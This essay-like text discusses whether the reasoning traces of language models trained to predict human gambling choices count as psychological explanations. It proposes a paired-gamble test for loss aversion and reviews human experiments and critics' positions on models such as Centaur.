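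Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated that people weight a loss about 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. If value is otherwise proportional to money, the first gamble is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 10 = −1.25 to such a person, so they refuse it. The second gamble has no losses, so it is worth 15, and they prefer it to the sure $10.

Someone who maximises expected value takes both gambles, because each is worth $5 more on average than the alternative. The remaining candidate is constant absolute risk aversion, under which a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money they already have. The usual formula gives an amount x the utility −e^(−ax), where a larger a means more caution. Adding $10 to every outcome multiplies the expected utility of both options by e^(−10a), so the same option is still better.

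| Type of person | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, with a loss weight of 2.25 | Refuses | Takes |
| Maximises expected value | Takes | Takes |
| Constant risk aversion, a below about 0.048 | Takes | Takes |
| Constant risk aversion, a above about 0.048 | Refuses | Refuses |

Only the loss-averse person switches. Constant risk aversion is also a strange explanation for refusing the first gamble, because anyone cautious enough to refuse it under this formula would also turn down an even chance of losing $15 or winning a billion dollars. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) describes a similar argument by the economist Matthew Rabin as one reason for explaining such refusals by loss aversion.

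The pair of gambles would not detect mild loss aversion, though, because anyone with a loss weight below 2 accepts the first gamble. Later estimates are often below 2. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites an average of 1.31 from 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses. Reducing the prize from $20 to $12 would solve this problem. Someone with a loss weight of 1.31 would value the first gamble at −0.55 and refuse it, while someone who maximised expected value would still accept.

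The test also assumes that people count gains and losses from zero. If they treat the sure $10 in the second problem as already theirs, ending up with nothing feels like losing $10, and winning $30 feels like gaining $20. The two problems are then the same, and a loss-averse person refuses both gambles. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that there is no formal theory of how people frame a choice, so refusing both doesn't rule out loss aversion. A trace that explains a choice by loss aversion should therefore specify what counts as a loss.

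### Trying the test on people

Researchers should give both problems to the same people and count how many switch in each direction. If people's attitudes are the same in both problems and they only make occasional mistakes, the two counts should be about equal. Loss aversion predicts that more people will refuse the first gamble and take the second than do the reverse.

Ert and Erev ran a test of this kind with 72 students playing for real money. In the first problem, the students chose between an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels and an even chance of winning or losing 20. The second problem was the same, but with 20 shekels added to every outcome. Loss aversion predicts more caution in the first problem, but 58% of the students took the riskier option in that problem and only 31% did in the second.

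One possible reason is that the riskier option in the second problem could leave students with nothing, while the safer one always paid something. The $30 gamble has the same flaw. Adding $15 instead of $10 would remove it, because the choice would then be between a sure $15 and an even chance of $35 or $5. With the smaller $12 prize, the gamble would pay $27 or $5, which averages only $1 more than the sure $15. That version would need more participants, since people may well choose almost at random when the difference is so small.

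Small changes in presentation mattered too. In another experiment, Ert and Erev offered students an even chance of winning or losing 1,000 agorot, which is 10 shekels. 32% accepted when asked whether they wanted to play, but 49% chose the gamble when the alternative was described as getting zero for certain. With the amounts in shekels, about half took the gamble under either wording. Loss aversion alone can't explain these differences, because the possible loss was the same every time.

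### Trying it on the model

Researchers should give the trained model the same two problems as the people, using amounts that don't appear in its training data. They can then compare its predictions with people's choices and read the reasons it gives for each prediction.

Suppose the model's traces cite loss aversion for the first gamble but not the second, yet it makes the same prediction for both. The remark then has no visible effect on the prediction, and deleting it would probably change little. Suppose instead that the model predicts many more takers for the second gamble, but people choose as Ert and Erev's students did. The trace might then be faithful to the model's prediction but wrong about people.

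Even if the predictions and the reasons both fit people's choices, the model might be repeating textbook theory. Loss aversion is among the best-known ideas in the field, and the backbone could have linked the word "lose" to it without any training on choices13k. The test is therefore most useful when people's choices differ from what textbooks predict. People might, for example, be loss-averse when the amounts are in cents but not when they are in dollars. If the model predicted this difference and gave a reason for it, it would be hard to argue that the model was only giving a plausible story. But the choices13k problems give amounts in dollars, so the model has had little chance to learn such an effect, and a failure would mainly show where its explanations stop applying.

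Researchers should also run the test on the untrained backbone and the predictor with a narrator. If these produced the same reasons and results, training on human choices would have added nothing to the explanation.

### The case for asking less

Some researchers would consider this testing unnecessary, because accurate prediction is valuable even if nobody can explain it. A public agency choosing between two versions of a pension letter mainly needs to know which will persuade more people to save. Accurate predictions also help theorists by showing how much of people's behaviour a good theory should account for. Psychology has many explanations that sound right but predict poorly, and a model that predicts well can help correct this.

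Explanations are also a form of communication, so we can judge them by what readers can do with them. If a trace suggests that people keep choosing a poor savings account because its return is guaranteed, the agency could try rewording the letter, even without proof that the trace is right. Readers' judgments are the right kind of evidence for this purpose, but asking readers which trace is more reasonable is a weak way to collect them. A better test would have people read traces for some problems and then predict the choices in others. If they predicted better than people who had seen only the choice proportions, they would have learned something from the traces. Wang accepts that a rationale can count as an explanation in this practical sense, but distinguishes this from a scientific claim about what caused a decision.

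Researchers often train an accurate model first and then use other techniques to work out which features of a problem its predictions depend on. Zhu and colleagues argue that these techniques can be unreliable and usually test only features that researchers have thought of. In their method, reinforcement learning improves predictions and explanations together, and the model searches for the explanations itself. The team concedes that people may sometimes come up with more creative ideas.

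Training should make ideas that lead to bad predictions less common. But because the reward depends on the prediction, not the explanation, training can't favour one explanation over another unless they lead to different predictions on the training problems. The method therefore optimises explanations only in the sense that it finds text that leads to accurate predictions.

The most modest defence of traces is that they can give researchers ideas for experiments. Hullman and colleagues accept this. They warn against trusting a model's account of its own reasoning, but they describe the traces in Zhu and colleagues' study as possible input for later studies and theories about mechanisms. They also think language models have an advantage over human participants because researchers can examine a model's internal activity as well as its stated reasons.

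A source of ideas is useful only if enough of the ideas are worth testing. Hullman and colleagues cite a large replication project in which language models stood in for the participants of 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, they reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a single model had both rates, it would support true and false hypotheses about equally often, so it would be useless for screening ideas. Those models were simulating participants, not writing theories, so the figures don't apply directly to traces, but they are a reason to record how many trace-inspired hypotheses are confirmed in experiments with people. Hullman and colleagues also cite a warning that language models can make a narrow search for ideas feel broad.

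### Where the disagreement lies

Orr and colleagues take the strictest position. They argue that any theory of cognition must be founded on mechanism, so a model that only predicts cannot lead to one, however accurate it becomes. They ask what researchers would learn if Centaur predicted no better than chance. The fault could lie in the training data, the fine-tuning method, the network's design or any of its 70 billion parameters, and none of these is an idea about the mind. They recommend that Centaur's developers drop their theoretical ambitions and focus on prediction for practical uses, such as disaster response and medicine.

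*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* reports that general language models given a description of the two-step task, but no training on it, came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences weren't statistically significant. The paper uses such results to warn against the "ascription fallacy", the assumption that a system that performs like people must also work like them.

Zhu and colleagues' model avoids part of Orr and colleagues' criticism because its traces name mechanisms. People's choices between the pair of gambles could show that a statement such as "people weight losses more heavily than gains" is wrong. But if the model's predictions failed, its developers could still blame the prompt or the training and keep the statement. The statement becomes properly testable only when someone works out its implications for particular gambles, which a formula would specify.

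Orr and colleagues also value theories for more than their predictions, citing the physicist Richard Feynman's point that two theories with identical predictions can inspire different new ideas. This supports their case against Centaur, which produces no readable ideas. It also supports reading traces, since a trace that leads a psychologist to a good experiment has served one purpose of a theory, even if the trace is wrong.

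Critics accept that these models predict well, and both Wang and Hullman and colleagues accept that traces can suggest hypotheses. According to Wang, the main opposing view is that an accurate prediction with a psychologically plausible reason is already an explanation. On this view, the loss-aversion test is unnecessary, whereas Wang holds that the claim to have an explanation depends on such tests.

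The critics also want different things from an explanation. Suppose the trained model passed several versions of the loss-aversion test and the predictor with a narrator failed. Wang could accept the limited explanation that loss aversion shaped these people's choices in this kind of task. Orr and colleagues would probably still ask what mental process makes losses count for more, because a loss weight of 2.25 describes only the preference.

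The choice of standard also affects how researchers use existing results. Zhu and colleagues, for example, suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. An interesting pattern is almost enough to support that as advice about what to study next, but to show why people chose the $27 or the gamble, researchers would need an experiment in which a rational account and its rivals predict different choices.
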